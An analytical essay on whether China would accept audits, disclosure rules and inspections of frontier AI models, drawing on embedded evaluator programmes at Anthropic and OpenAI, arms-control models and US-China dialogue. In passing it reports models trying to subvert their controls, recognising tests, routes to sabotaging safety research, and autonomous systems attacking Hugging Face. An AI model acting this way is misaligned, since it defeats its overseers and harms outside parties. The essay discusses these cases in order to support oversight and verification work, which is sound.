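# Would China Accept Audits and Disclosure Rules for AI Models, and What Follows for International AI Governance

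## What an audit of a foreign AI model would involve

International AI governance is the effort by states to agree on common rules for artificial intelligence. Most proposals concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. A few companies build them, most of them American or Chinese. A rule that binds both countries is of little use to either unless each can check whether the other follows it. Such a rule therefore depends largely on whether China, whose government shares little with outsiders, would let foreigners examine what its developers do. The same would apply to any other closed state that builds such models.

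An audit is an examination of a model, its developer or its computers by someone other than the developer. A disclosure requirement is a legal duty to give specified information about a model to a regulator or the public. Verification means checking whether a party to an agreement is keeping it, without relying on that party's word. The party being checked is the prover, and the party checking it is the verifier. An audit can serve as verification if the verifier trusts the auditor, but a disclosure alone cannot, because the prover writes it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief *Verification of Frontier AI* likewise states that self-reporting by developers does not replace outside oversight.

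States would insist on more than each other's word. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a government will hesitate to limit its own AI if it cannot tell whether its rivals are doing the same, because it could lose ground by holding back alone. For some dangers, holding back alone would also achieve little. If a badly secured system in any country could help terrorists obtain weapons of mass destruction, one country's caution does not remove the threat.

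If a rule required developers to test each new frontier model for such dangers before releasing it widely, a verifier would have to establish that the models on the developer's list are the ones it trained, that they pass the tests, and that no other model was trained on undeclared chips. Even an accurate test report would establish only part of this.

### Three meanings of "accepting audits"

A company may obey a foreign law in order to sell in a foreign market. The European Union's AI Act, for example, applies to Chinese firms that offer their models in the EU. The company decides whether to comply, and it can leave the market if the requirements are too burdensome. This arrangement doesn't require an agreement with the company's government.

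A state may instead let foreign or international inspectors in under an agreement, as many states do for the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that they do not divert nuclear material to weapons. A government concedes far more this way, because it gives up some control over who sees what and has to keep admitting inspectors even when it would rather not.

Two states may also exchange information because both find it useful. The usual example is an incident channel, through which governments agree to warn each other of serious AI incidents. The exchange involves no inspections, and either state can withhold whatever it likes.

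Evidence that China would accept one of these is only weak evidence that it would accept the others. For example, a Chinese developer might file safety papers in Brussels even if Beijing would not admit inspectors to a data centre.

### A ladder of access

Outsiders can look at a model from several depths, and each deeper look costs the prover more of its secrecy.

| Access | What the verifier learns | What the prover puts at risk |
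|---|---|---|
| Published documents | What the developer chooses to tell | Very little |
| Test results shared with a regulator | Results, known failures and safeguards, in the developer's own account | Weak points an attacker could use; commercial plans |
| Querying the model | What the model can do and how it behaves under test | Abilities of unreleased models; raw reasoning that rivals could train on |
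| Working inside the developer | How the company trains, monitors and uses its models | Training methods, model design and, at worst, the weights (the trained numbers that make up a model) |
| Inspecting or monitoring data centres | How much computing takes place, and whether declared work accounts for it | Location and size of strategic computing; models and data on the chips |

Published documents are the easiest evidence for an auditor to get. OpenAI, for example, publishes a "system card", a report on abilities and risks, with its major models. In its reply in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), the company wrote that it includes outside testers' findings in these reports "where possible and relevant", a judgment OpenAI makes itself.

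Confidential reporting to a regulator goes a step further. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists the EU, the United States and China as places with rules or initiatives under which developers document and report what their systems can do. A private case suggests how much a confidential file can add. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the internal version of a report by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. The three, who belong to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low. But according to the Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, they concluded from the unpublished passages that the company's monitoring was weaker, and some routes to sabotaging safety research riskier,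 than a reader of the public version would assume. So the public version was misleading by omission, at least on those points, and only someone with the full file could know that.

A verifier who can query the model does not have to rely on the developer's account of it. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* reports that the company has supported tests of this kind on unreleased models since GPT-4. OpenAI gave early versions of its o3 model to government institutes in the United States and Britain and to private laboratories. A foreign government body has therefore already examined an American frontier model before release, although that government was an ally.

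Chinese models are in one respect easier for outsiders to test, because several leading Chinese developers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists tests of DeepSeek and Qwen models in 2025, each labeled "No company involvement". METR didn't need anyone in China to agree to these tests, but it could test only the finished models after publication, when it was too late to stop their release.

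Even with the developer's help, querying has limits. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write that outside evaluators often get restricted access, little information and little time, and that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI provides for "appropriate" access without defining it. Apollo Research, another evaluator, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the worst risks arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release, and that many depend on the company's own monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. Its example is the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The trouble began much earlier in development, so a test of the final version could not have caught it. Models may also notice that they are being tested.

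That is the case for putting outsiders inside the developer, which Anthropic and OpenAI both began to do in 2026. No such practice exists yet for data centres. Suppose an operator declares that its chips spent March answering customers' questions. A power meter that both sides trust would record how much electricity the chips drew, and the verifier would compare that with what the declared work should need. A surplus would suggest hidden training. The meter cannot show what the chips were computing, which protects the operator's confidential work but limits what the verifier can learn. But even basic facts such as a site's location or capacity can reveal strategic information. Baker and colleagues thought in 2025 that such methods could eventually work between rival states, but many of the devices had not yet been built or tested against serious attempts to cheat them.

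### How far Western developers have gone

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators continuing, "employee-like" access. He called this "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments", meaning commitments to deliberately limit the speed of frontier development. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised similar access the same month. Gyges (2026) quotes and attacks Amodei's pledge in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*

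Earlier arrangements were looser. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and gave it non-public information about how they used and monitored those models. Any of the four could withdraw without the public finding out. METR admitted that its need for good relations with the companies influenced both this design and how hard it pushed back when they asked for redactions.

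Anthropic announced the new terms on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR staff received company hardware, desks and access to internal tools, roughly matching what Anthropic's own risk assessment team has. Anthropic withheld customer data, legally privileged material and, as a rule, the architecture of its models. According to 春夏冬, Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators also work with other companies, a leak would do great harm, and the design seldom matters when judging risk. METR must keep the six separate from the rest of its staff. It may publish without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic can demand the removal of information in categories fixed beforehand and makes the final decision on what belongs in them. METR may tell readers what access it actually had.

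The first large test of such access came three weeks later. METR staff, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, had worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at around twice its earlier rate. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) warns at the start that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, and it printed a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers have to trust METR's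 assessment of the evidence it could not discuss.

OpenAI's programme is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, names four assessors, each with its own subject: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently (Apollo's statement, quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

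Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, gets six weeks from early December with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI approves each participating staff member and decides on any request for more access. Transluce may not publish anything about internal-only models, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

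Critics made the same complaint about the whole programme. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Mowshowitz thinks the programme falls short of Altman's promise but is still glad of it, since nobody forced OpenAI to act.

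Gyges is also troubled that the arrangement is voluntary, and objects that METR has too few people, too many social ties to the industry and no power that Anthropic cannot take away. The October terms partly address this because Anthropic gave up its veto over publication, but they remain a private contract. Anthropic is due to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

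These cases give grounds for caution about audits between hostile countries. Anthropic and OpenAI chose evaluators they already knew, yet still withheld designs, internal messages or evidence. Anthropic said it did so to keep the material from competitors. A Chinese company facing an American inspector, or an American company facing a Chinese one, would have the same worry and would also suspect the inspector of working for an intelligence service. Even an honest inspector could have the company's secrets stolen. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality and a practice of referring to the most sensitive models only by codename. Even so, METR (2026) disclosed two near misses in August. Attackers had stolen a key to public models in March, and others had probed its systems in May and tried to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained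 nothing sensitive.

An international check, however, might require much less access than having an auditor work in the developer's office. An auditor can confirm that a developer ran a given test before release without reading its internal messages.

### The competing answers

Some observers expect China to refuse any check that lets foreigners see inside its developers or data centres. They think governance has to rely on measures that don't need Beijing's consent, such as testing published models, restricting chips and gathering intelligence. Others think China would accept checks that are narrow, protect secrets and apply equally to the United States. Still others doubt that Washington would agree to those terms, which would make American reluctance as much of an obstacle as Chinese secrecy.

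Analysts disagree partly about how much Chinese developers already disclose and how China has treated foreign inspectors in other fields. They also disagree about technology. Expert estimates collected by the UN Scientific Advisory Board of what it would take to build checks into AI hardware range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". American export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips to China, may give Beijing a reason to negotiate or to refuse to negotiate. It is also uncertain whether the United States would let Chinese inspectors see what American companies have so far shown, with redactions, to evaluators they chose themselves.

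## The case that China will refuse, and what governance would remain

Before Xi Jinping's planned visit to the United States in September 2026, American officials hoped to set up a joint working group on AI, staffed by officials who understood the technology and had authority to negotiate. Jiang Tianjiao, an AI expert at Fudan University in Shanghai, thought even this was unlikely, though the group would not have inspected anything. In ChinaTechNews' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026), he expects little beyond a statement of principles, although each government might take its own safety steps and perhaps share more information. He adds that progress "might also need some accident or crisis".

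Jiang did not discuss inspections, but a government that hesitates to join a committee seems unlikely to let foreigners into its data centres. In November Donald Trump said he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that China's record of their meeting is short and adds little detail.

### Why Beijing might say no

ChinaTechNews reports that China has long resisted bilateral negotiations with the United States in fields where it believes it is behind, and by one estimate it has access to a seventh as much computing power as America. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that an agreement holding both countries at their present level would keep China second, which it will not accept permanently. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that Yuyuan Tantian, a social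 media account tied to Chinese state television, suspects Washington might use safety talks to hold back Chinese technology. Such critics could point to Amodei, who in September called for a global slowdown and also advocated blocking sales of chip-making equipment to China. Chinese state media called the slowdown a ploy.

Each side is also suspicious of visitors from the other. American officials allege that China sends spies to "track-two" dialogues, where academics and retired officials meet. China's intelligence chief, Chen Yixin, wrote in September that "hostile forces" were using AI-generated content to spread political rumours. Inspectors with access to data centres would attract far more suspicion than academics at a conference.

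Seth Center, who helped lead the American side at official AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, thinks China's heavily scripted diplomacy is also a practical obstacle because it does not suit a subject as new and changeable as AI. Other American veterans of such talks say it is hard to ensure that the Chinese participants have authority to negotiate rather than just repeat prepared points. It is also hard to know which agency to deal with. According to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), China sent officials from five government bodies and a Communist Party office to Geneva. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, later wrote that the dialogue "failed to deliver meaningful progress".

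Beijing could fix some of this by centralising AI decisions that are now spread over several agencies. Wang Yiwei of Renmin University thinks the party might be ready to set up a "leading group" on AI to do so. The Geneva talks failed partly because the Americans wanted a technical discussion and the Chinese wanted a broader one, a disagreement more about the agenda than about secrecy.

These witnesses all describe talks, and none describes Beijing turning down a particular, limited inspection. Their testimony is therefore better evidence that negotiations would be slow than that China would refuse every check. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, also doubt that Beijing's current position is permanent. They attribute its rejection of a slowdown to geopolitics and think Beijing could change its position if Chinese companies saw signs of catastrophic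 risk in their own models.

### Why a state with nothing to hide may refuse inspectors

Even a government that meant to keep its word could have reason to refuse. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that monitoring has to reveal enough to expose cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state could use what it learns to attack or out-arm the state it inspects. Sometimes no level of monitoring meets both conditions.

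In their model, one state may try to arm and another watches it. In each period the first state can pay a cost k to attempt to arm, and the attempt succeeds with probability λ. The watching state detects an attempt with probability τ, which is lower if it relies on its own intelligence and higher if it also has inspectors on the ground. The first state keeps to a deal if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − P) − k

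S is the value the deal creates by sparing both states an arms race or a war, which is also the most the monitoring state could offer as a reward. W is what the monitored state could expect from a conflict after newly arming, P is what it gets if caught and punished, and δ is the weight it gives to the future. The left side is its expected loss from cheating. It loses the reward if the attempt succeeds, because the new weapons become obvious, or if the attempt fails and the other side notices. The right side is the expected gain from cheating, minus the cost. Solving for τ gives the minimum monitoring a deal needs.

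There is also a maximum. Let A(τ) be what the watching state could expect from a conflict, given everything that monitoring at level τ has taught it, and N what the first state gets when no deal exists. A deal with inspectors also requires

1 + δA(τ) − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)N] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

The left side adds what the watching state could take by exploiting its inspections to what the inspected state could take by expelling the inspectors and arming. The right side is the total value of lasting peace. The 1 is the value of the current period, which passes before either state can act. If the left side is larger, no division of the benefits will keep both states in the deal.

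So no deal exists when neither the watching state's own intelligence nor the most intrusive inspection that is still safe reaches the minimum. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that the main results still hold when both states can arm.

In this model, if inspections revealed only whether a state was cheating, some level of monitoring would always be enough to make a deal possible, however much the state stood to gain by cheating. Sceptics therefore have to show that AI inspections would expose other secrets, not just that China would like to cheat. But the model assumes that one period's effort is likely to change little, so the watching state has time to react. If a hidden AI project could pull decisively ahead very quickly, even certain detection might come too late.

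A Chinese refusal could mislead Washington, as Iraq's did. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. They needed access to the presidential palaces, where Saddam Hussein lived, and to the security office responsible for both concealing weapons programmes and protecting him. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took his refusals as evidence of hidden weapons, and the 2003 invasion followed.

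A weak state may also want to conceal how weak it is. In 1932 the British Admiralty opposed inspections partly because some of its stocks of war material had fallen so low that it could accept the risk only while other countries did not know about the shortages. The First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". China has perhaps a seventh of America's computing power, and it might have the same reason to stop inspectors from counting its chips.

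By Coe and Vaynman's criteria, China's AI industry looks like a difficult case. Inspections do a state more harm when its government controls the press and conceals much of what it does, and when the sites hold other secrets. They also have to be more intrusive when the forbidden activity resembles a permitted one, and a company could use the same chips to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions. Governments could avoid that problem by banning large data centres, which are easy to see, but Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that states do not want to limit valuable civilian uses of a technology just to curb military competition.

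The Cold War precedent is more encouraging. When the United States and the Soviet Union first negotiated over intermediate-range missiles, from 1980 to 1983, Washington proposed inspections "anytime anywhere". The Soviets refused, and American officials eventually concluded that they could not accept such inspections either. In the second round, the Americans proposed access to only one production facility, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders decided that inspections might embarrass their military but would hardly weaken it. The resulting INF Treaty eliminated the whole class of land-based intermediate-range missiles.

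So a closed state did accept foreign inspectors once the two sides designed inspections that exposed less. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral third party could also limit exposure by reporting only whether a state was complying. But each government would have to believe that the other could not infiltrate that party, and Iraq's experience makes that harder to believe.

### How likely detection has to be

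A simpler calculation shows why beliefs about AI matter so much. Suppose a state gains g if it cheats and nobody notices, and loses L if it is caught. If the chance of detection is p, cheating brings it (1 − p)g − pL on average, and complying brings it nothing. The state therefore does better by complying when

p > g/(g + L)

Two hypothetical cases show the range. If g is 1 and L is 4, a detection chance above 20% is enough. This might describe a developer that risks heavy sanctions by skipping a required safety test to save a few weeks. If g is 9 and L is 1, the chance must exceed 90%. This is closer to the position of a government that thinks a secret project could give it a permanent lead.

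Belief in a decisive lead raises g and lowers L, because a state that wins outright has little to fear from punishment. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) defines a decisive strategic advantage as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes everywhere and keep that position indefinitely. It notes that governments may grow more worried about such an advantage as AI improves, even if nobody knows whether it is technically possible.

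*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares this with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power gains from striking first only if the prize is worth more than

V* = [I + (1 − π)D]/π

where π is the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal before it can retaliate, D is the damage from retaliation and I is an up-front cost. With I at 1 and D at 100, again invented figures, a 10% chance of success means that the prize must be worth 910. At 90% it need be worth only about 12. Nuclear deterrence holds because π is small. In the race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual work, the paper assumes that a winner who keeps control of its system dominates every rival. Nobody is then left to retaliate.

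Most of the argument depends on that assumption, which is open to dispute. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligent AI, and others who expect espionage to make any lead short-lived. They also write that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. ChinaTechNews, by contrast, describes Chinese laboratories as no less focused on superintelligence than their American rivals. Both may be right, since a company's ambitions can differ from its government's policy. Compliance with a treaty would depend on the government's estimate of g.

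Fear of losing control of AI, by contrast, lowers the required chance of detection. A state that secretly builds a system it cannot control also harms itself, even if no inspector finds out, and that possible harm reduces g. If g fell from 9 to 1 while L stayed at 1, the required chance of detection would drop from 90% to 50%. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to study when self-interest would lead states to stop racing. A government might therefore reject inspections while its main worry is falling behind but accept them after a serious accident, which fits Jiang's remark about a crisis.

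The formula also assumes that a state is punished whenever it is caught cheating. NIPP (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, doubts this. It argues that Washington is typically reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the agreement, and keeps observing the terms long after the other side has stopped. If only a quarter of detected violations led to punishment, and the cheat otherwise kept its gain, the chance of detection needed in the first example above would rise from 20% to 80%. An analysis in War on the Rocks replies that arms control has proved possible in tense periods as well as calm ones, and that people often misunderstand what violations do to an agreement. NIPP's objection would still apply to a treaty that left the response to each violation entirely to the politics of the day.

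### An agency of allies, with access as the reward

If China did refuse, other states could still regulate AI among themselves. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) describes an international agency that would grow out of the network of government AI safety institutes, most of them in countries allied with the United States. The agency would start by testing frontier models, then develop common safeguards, monitor compliance with them and try out inspections of data centres. To press states to comply, a second agreement would allow only those whose regulation the agency had certified to import advanced AI chips. A registry would identify each chip individually, and random audits would check where chips had gone.

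The plan takes advantage of how few companies make these chips. Belfield notes that many steps in the supply chain have only one to three suppliers, whereas the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control have between six and 59 manufacturers each. Belfield does not share the sceptics' view of China, and the plan's last phase includes agreements with adversaries, but a sceptic could adopt all the earlier phases.

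Such an agency would cover American developers, who make up a large part of the frontier. It would learn nothing from inside Chinese data centres, and it could not stop a Chinese company from training a dangerous model on chips it already had or bought at home. The reward may also attract China less than it once did. China has often asked for looser chip controls as a condition for discussing AI, but an adviser to its government told ChinaTechNews that Beijing may no longer see a need to link the two, because Chinese laboratories have released a run of impressive models since April. Belfield acknowledges that the case for the plan would be weaker if better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, made large concentrations of chips less important.

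Governments can also set conditions on access to their markets, such as requiring an independent audit before a foreign company sells a model there. Such a condition would not cover a model that the company used only internally or supplied only to the Chinese state. An open-weight model can also spread without anyone selling it, although foreign testers can examine it once it is released.

Belfield urges patience with such gaps, because the nuclear regime took decades to build and rules, once they exist, create pressure to close loopholes and stop free-riding. This is a reasonable defence of starting with allies, but it is less reassuring to anyone who expects the most dangerous systems within a few years.

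### Watching from outside

A state can also monitor a rival without the rival's cooperation, through satellites, intercepted communications and spies. Some arms agreements have relied on these methods alone. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s could limit large warships without inspections because a battleship took years to build in open view. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze on strategic weapons in 1964 but later reached a similar agreement, SALT I. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to improvements in satellites.

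Frontier data centres are somewhat like battleships in that foreign intelligence would probably notice something so large. Belfield estimated that a data centre capable of the largest training run possible by 2030 would use about five gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people. Finding out what the chips were doing would be much harder, since a data centre that trains a forbidden model may look the same from above as one that serves customers. Rendall and colleagues add that AI cannot be counted like planes or missiles and that even developers' own measures of its abilities are imprecise. Intelligence could therefore check compliance with a limit on the size of data centres more easily than with a rule about testing models.

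Outside estimates can also be too low or too high. American intelligence missed much of Iraq's nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War and learned of most of its biological programme only when Saddam's son-in-law defected. By 2002 it wrongly believed the programmes were continuing, because analysts knew how well Iraq could hide things and did not treat the lack of evidence as a sign that the programmes had ended. A government that relied only on spies for information about China's AI laboratories could make either mistake.

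josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, therefore combines such methods with others that need both countries' cooperation. The scenario there begins after a "warning shot", an accident serious enough to change minds but not to cause a catastrophe.

### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a harsher substitute for inspections in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argued that any superpower would threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project before the rival could turn its lead into an insurmountable advantage. If each side expected this from the other, neither would try to build superintelligence. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

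*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how a state might carry out such a threat. It might begin by launching cyberattacks or corrupting a rival's model, and in extreme cases destroy data centres or the factories that supply their chips. The arrangement would be stable only if each side could see what the other was building and could disrupt it.

The nuclear comparison is weak in one important respect. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, so each side knows what would trigger retaliation. Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI development has no equally clear line. A training run that one government considers routine might look to the other like the start of a bid for dominance. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, similarly concludes that the proposal does not yet meet the conditions for stable deterrence, which include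 a red line that both sides understand and a believable threat to respond when one of them crosses it.

The threat may also become harder to carry out. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, expect that leading AI projects could use their own systems to find and fix security flaws until even a hostile state could not break in. The only remaining threat would be a missile strike, which they consider dangerously unstable. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States, both nuclear powers, going to war over a rival's apparently harmless research, although they think a government might take the risk if it could see that the other side's AI was rapidly improving itself.

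Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply to the critics that capable states would probably make such threats anyway, so the useful work is to find measures that keep the situation stable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* also suggests that mutual sabotage may be the default. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that mutual deterrence would slow both countries down, unlike an open race. If sabotage is the default, that is a reason to prepare for it, but sabotage would still be unsafe, and it would not stop terrorists from misusing a badly secured model of ordinary ability.

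Sabotage also depends on knowing where a rival's projects are and how advanced they are, which is the information that sceptics expect China to withhold. The threat of sabotage would give Beijing another reason to withhold it, because an inspector's map of a data centre could also be used to choose targets. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the threat lowers the level of inspection that China could safely accept. A government that wanted to keep both inspection and sabotage as options would have to offer some assurance that it would not use its inspectors' findings in this way.

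## The case that China would accept mutual and limited checks

On 24 November 2026, twelve Chinese and Western authors published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper on how their countries could check each other's AI developers. It was published by the Safe AI Forum, a US-based organisation that brings Chinese and Western scientists together. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that verification would let each country pursue a shared safety commitment with more confidence that the other was keeping it, which could widen the range of cross-border dangers on which the two can cooperate. They look to past cooperation for lessons about the possibilities and limits.

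Much of the work, in their account, is turning a broad goal into a claim that someone can check. "Companies should not release dangerous models" is too vague to verify. A more useful claim might be that a company ran specified biological-weapons tests on a particular model before releasing it, and that the score stayed below a set limit.

Shih and colleagues discuss oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based ways of verifying such claims. For the hypothetical claim about biological tests, oversight might mean an auditor who watches the test or reads the records. A proof might be a cryptographic certificate that a given score came from a given model, which the verifier could confirm without receiving the model. Infrastructure might mean devices in a data centre that record how its chips are used. They reasonably treat the approaches as complementary. An auditor can judge whether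 the tests were any good, which a certificate cannot show, but the verifier has to trust the auditor. Neither an audit nor a certificate would reveal a model that the company never declared, but monitoring the chips might.

According to the paper, these mechanisms differ in maturity, and finding arrangements that both sides could accept will take more research, testing, and contact with public authorities and industry. The paper is therefore better evidence that Chinese scholars consider the subject worth preparing for than that Beijing would sign an agreement.

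### Checks before trust

Dong Ting, an associate professor at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), put the case more bluntly in August in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026). She begins by complaining that when Anthropic limited its Mythos model to selected institutions in April, the judgment that it was dangerous relied mostly on standards that American institutions had written for American products. She adds that access then depended more on geopolitical camp than on safety record. In her view, terms such as "safety case" and "responsible scaling" describe real risks but also protect favoured companies and make export controls look respectable.

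Dong also accepts the American complaint that a Chinese safety pledge, however sincere, offers Washington little reassurance if no outsider can verify it. She thinks cooperation should come before trust, contrary to the usual advice. Cold War governments used seismic monitoring, satellite images and on-site inspections before they trusted each other, so that neither side had to rely on the other's good intentions.

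For AI, she proposes testing models before release to see whether they can write attack code, spread dangerous knowledge or deceive people. Third parties would run the tests in a way that others could repeat. After release, tamper-evident records would show which model ran, what tools it used and what it did. She writes that modern cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data.

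Much of her argument depends on this last claim. If she is right, AI inspections could reveal little more than whether a state is cheating, and Coe and Vaynman's model always allows a deal when inspections reveal only that. She admits that the benchmarks, tools and rules are far from settled, that governments will still quarrel over red lines and test data, and that models may behave differently when they recognise a test. A single certificate would therefore be worth little, and she wants verification to be "continuous, independent and jointly designed". But she mentions on-site inspections only as a Cold War precedent and does not propose that foreigners enter Chinese data centres.

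Her colleague Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, is less sure that checks can come first. Xiao (2026), in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设*, an essay that also appeared in *Foreign Policy*, calls the main obstacles political and says that progress in official talks will probably need "a minimum level of mutual confidence". She writes that it would help if governments avoided new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a meeting. The two positions are partly compatible. Good checks can replace trust that the other side is complying, but two governments still need enough confidence to meet and design them.

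Xiao's own proposals are also modest. She suggests a joint technical working group, common ground on testing methods and incident reports, and emergency contact points between agencies. These would involve exchanging information but not inspections. Sun Chenghao, another CISS fellow, writes in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) that nuclear weapons and other strategic capabilities are too sensitive for much mutual transparency soon, so he would start with less sensitive subjects.

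Some Western writers have reached Dong's conclusion by different reasoning. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, draws on years of work against money laundering to argue that a pact needs only to make cheating detectable and damaging enough to the cheater that complying is the better strategy. She proposes that the two governments agree in advance on warning signs, such as a sharp rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, and slow or stop specified development if those signs appear. Dong asks for tests and records but does not propose slowing or stopping development, and Beijing might find Dong's version much easier to accept.

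### What Chinese and Western scientists have signed

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) had dealt with audits two years earlier. The series began in 2023 at Ditchley Park in England. According to *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, from the Berkeley research centre CHAI, the conveners were Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, with Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua. The third meeting took place in Venice in September 2024, and Zhang's institute, Tsinghua AIR, lists verification among the meeting's topics.

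IDAIS's Venice statement, *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), goes further on audits than either Dong or Xiao. It calls for states to require independent audits before release, by third parties with enough access to a developer's "staff, systems and records" to verify the developer's claims. For the most capable models, states could also require independent experts to approve a safety case, the developer's quantitative argument that its system is safe, before further training.

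Such auditors would need roughly the kind of access METR now has at Anthropic. But under the Venice plan, each developer answers to its own government. An international body would bring national authorities together and make sure each adopts minimum measures, including model registration and disclosure. Countries would work towards recognising each other's safety rules, and might eventually make access to their markets depend on compliance.

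The plan puts checks by one state on another last. The signatories write that new methods "may" in future let states verify each other's claims, including declarations of large training runs. They have in mind independent audits, software records and mechanisms on AI chips. They want governments and philanthropists to fund research on methods that protect private information, and international teams to try to break those methods.

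Yao signed the Oxford, Beijing and Venice statements, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a page of the research organisation FAR.AI. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) reports that Xue Lan, a professor at Tsinghua, helped develop the Venice proposals. Chinese scientists who signed the Venice text endorsed intrusive domestic audits, but they committed to much less on foreign inspectors, a question the text leaves to later research.

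### The conditions, stated and inferred

The condition these writers state most openly is that the checks be designed jointly. Dong explicitly asks for joint design, Shih and colleagues write of "mutually trusted" research on verification, and the Venice signatories want international collaboration on the methods. If Beijing shares this view, it would probably reject even a good testing standard that Washington had drafted alone.

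Dong also says explicitly that independent checks must not expose "model weights or trade secrets", and the Venice statement similarly calls for privacy-preserving methods. Chinese companies that publish their weights would lose little from checks on released models, but more from checks on unreleased models or checks that revealed how they train. American companies have the same worry, so the two sides may find this condition one of the easier ones to agree on in principle.

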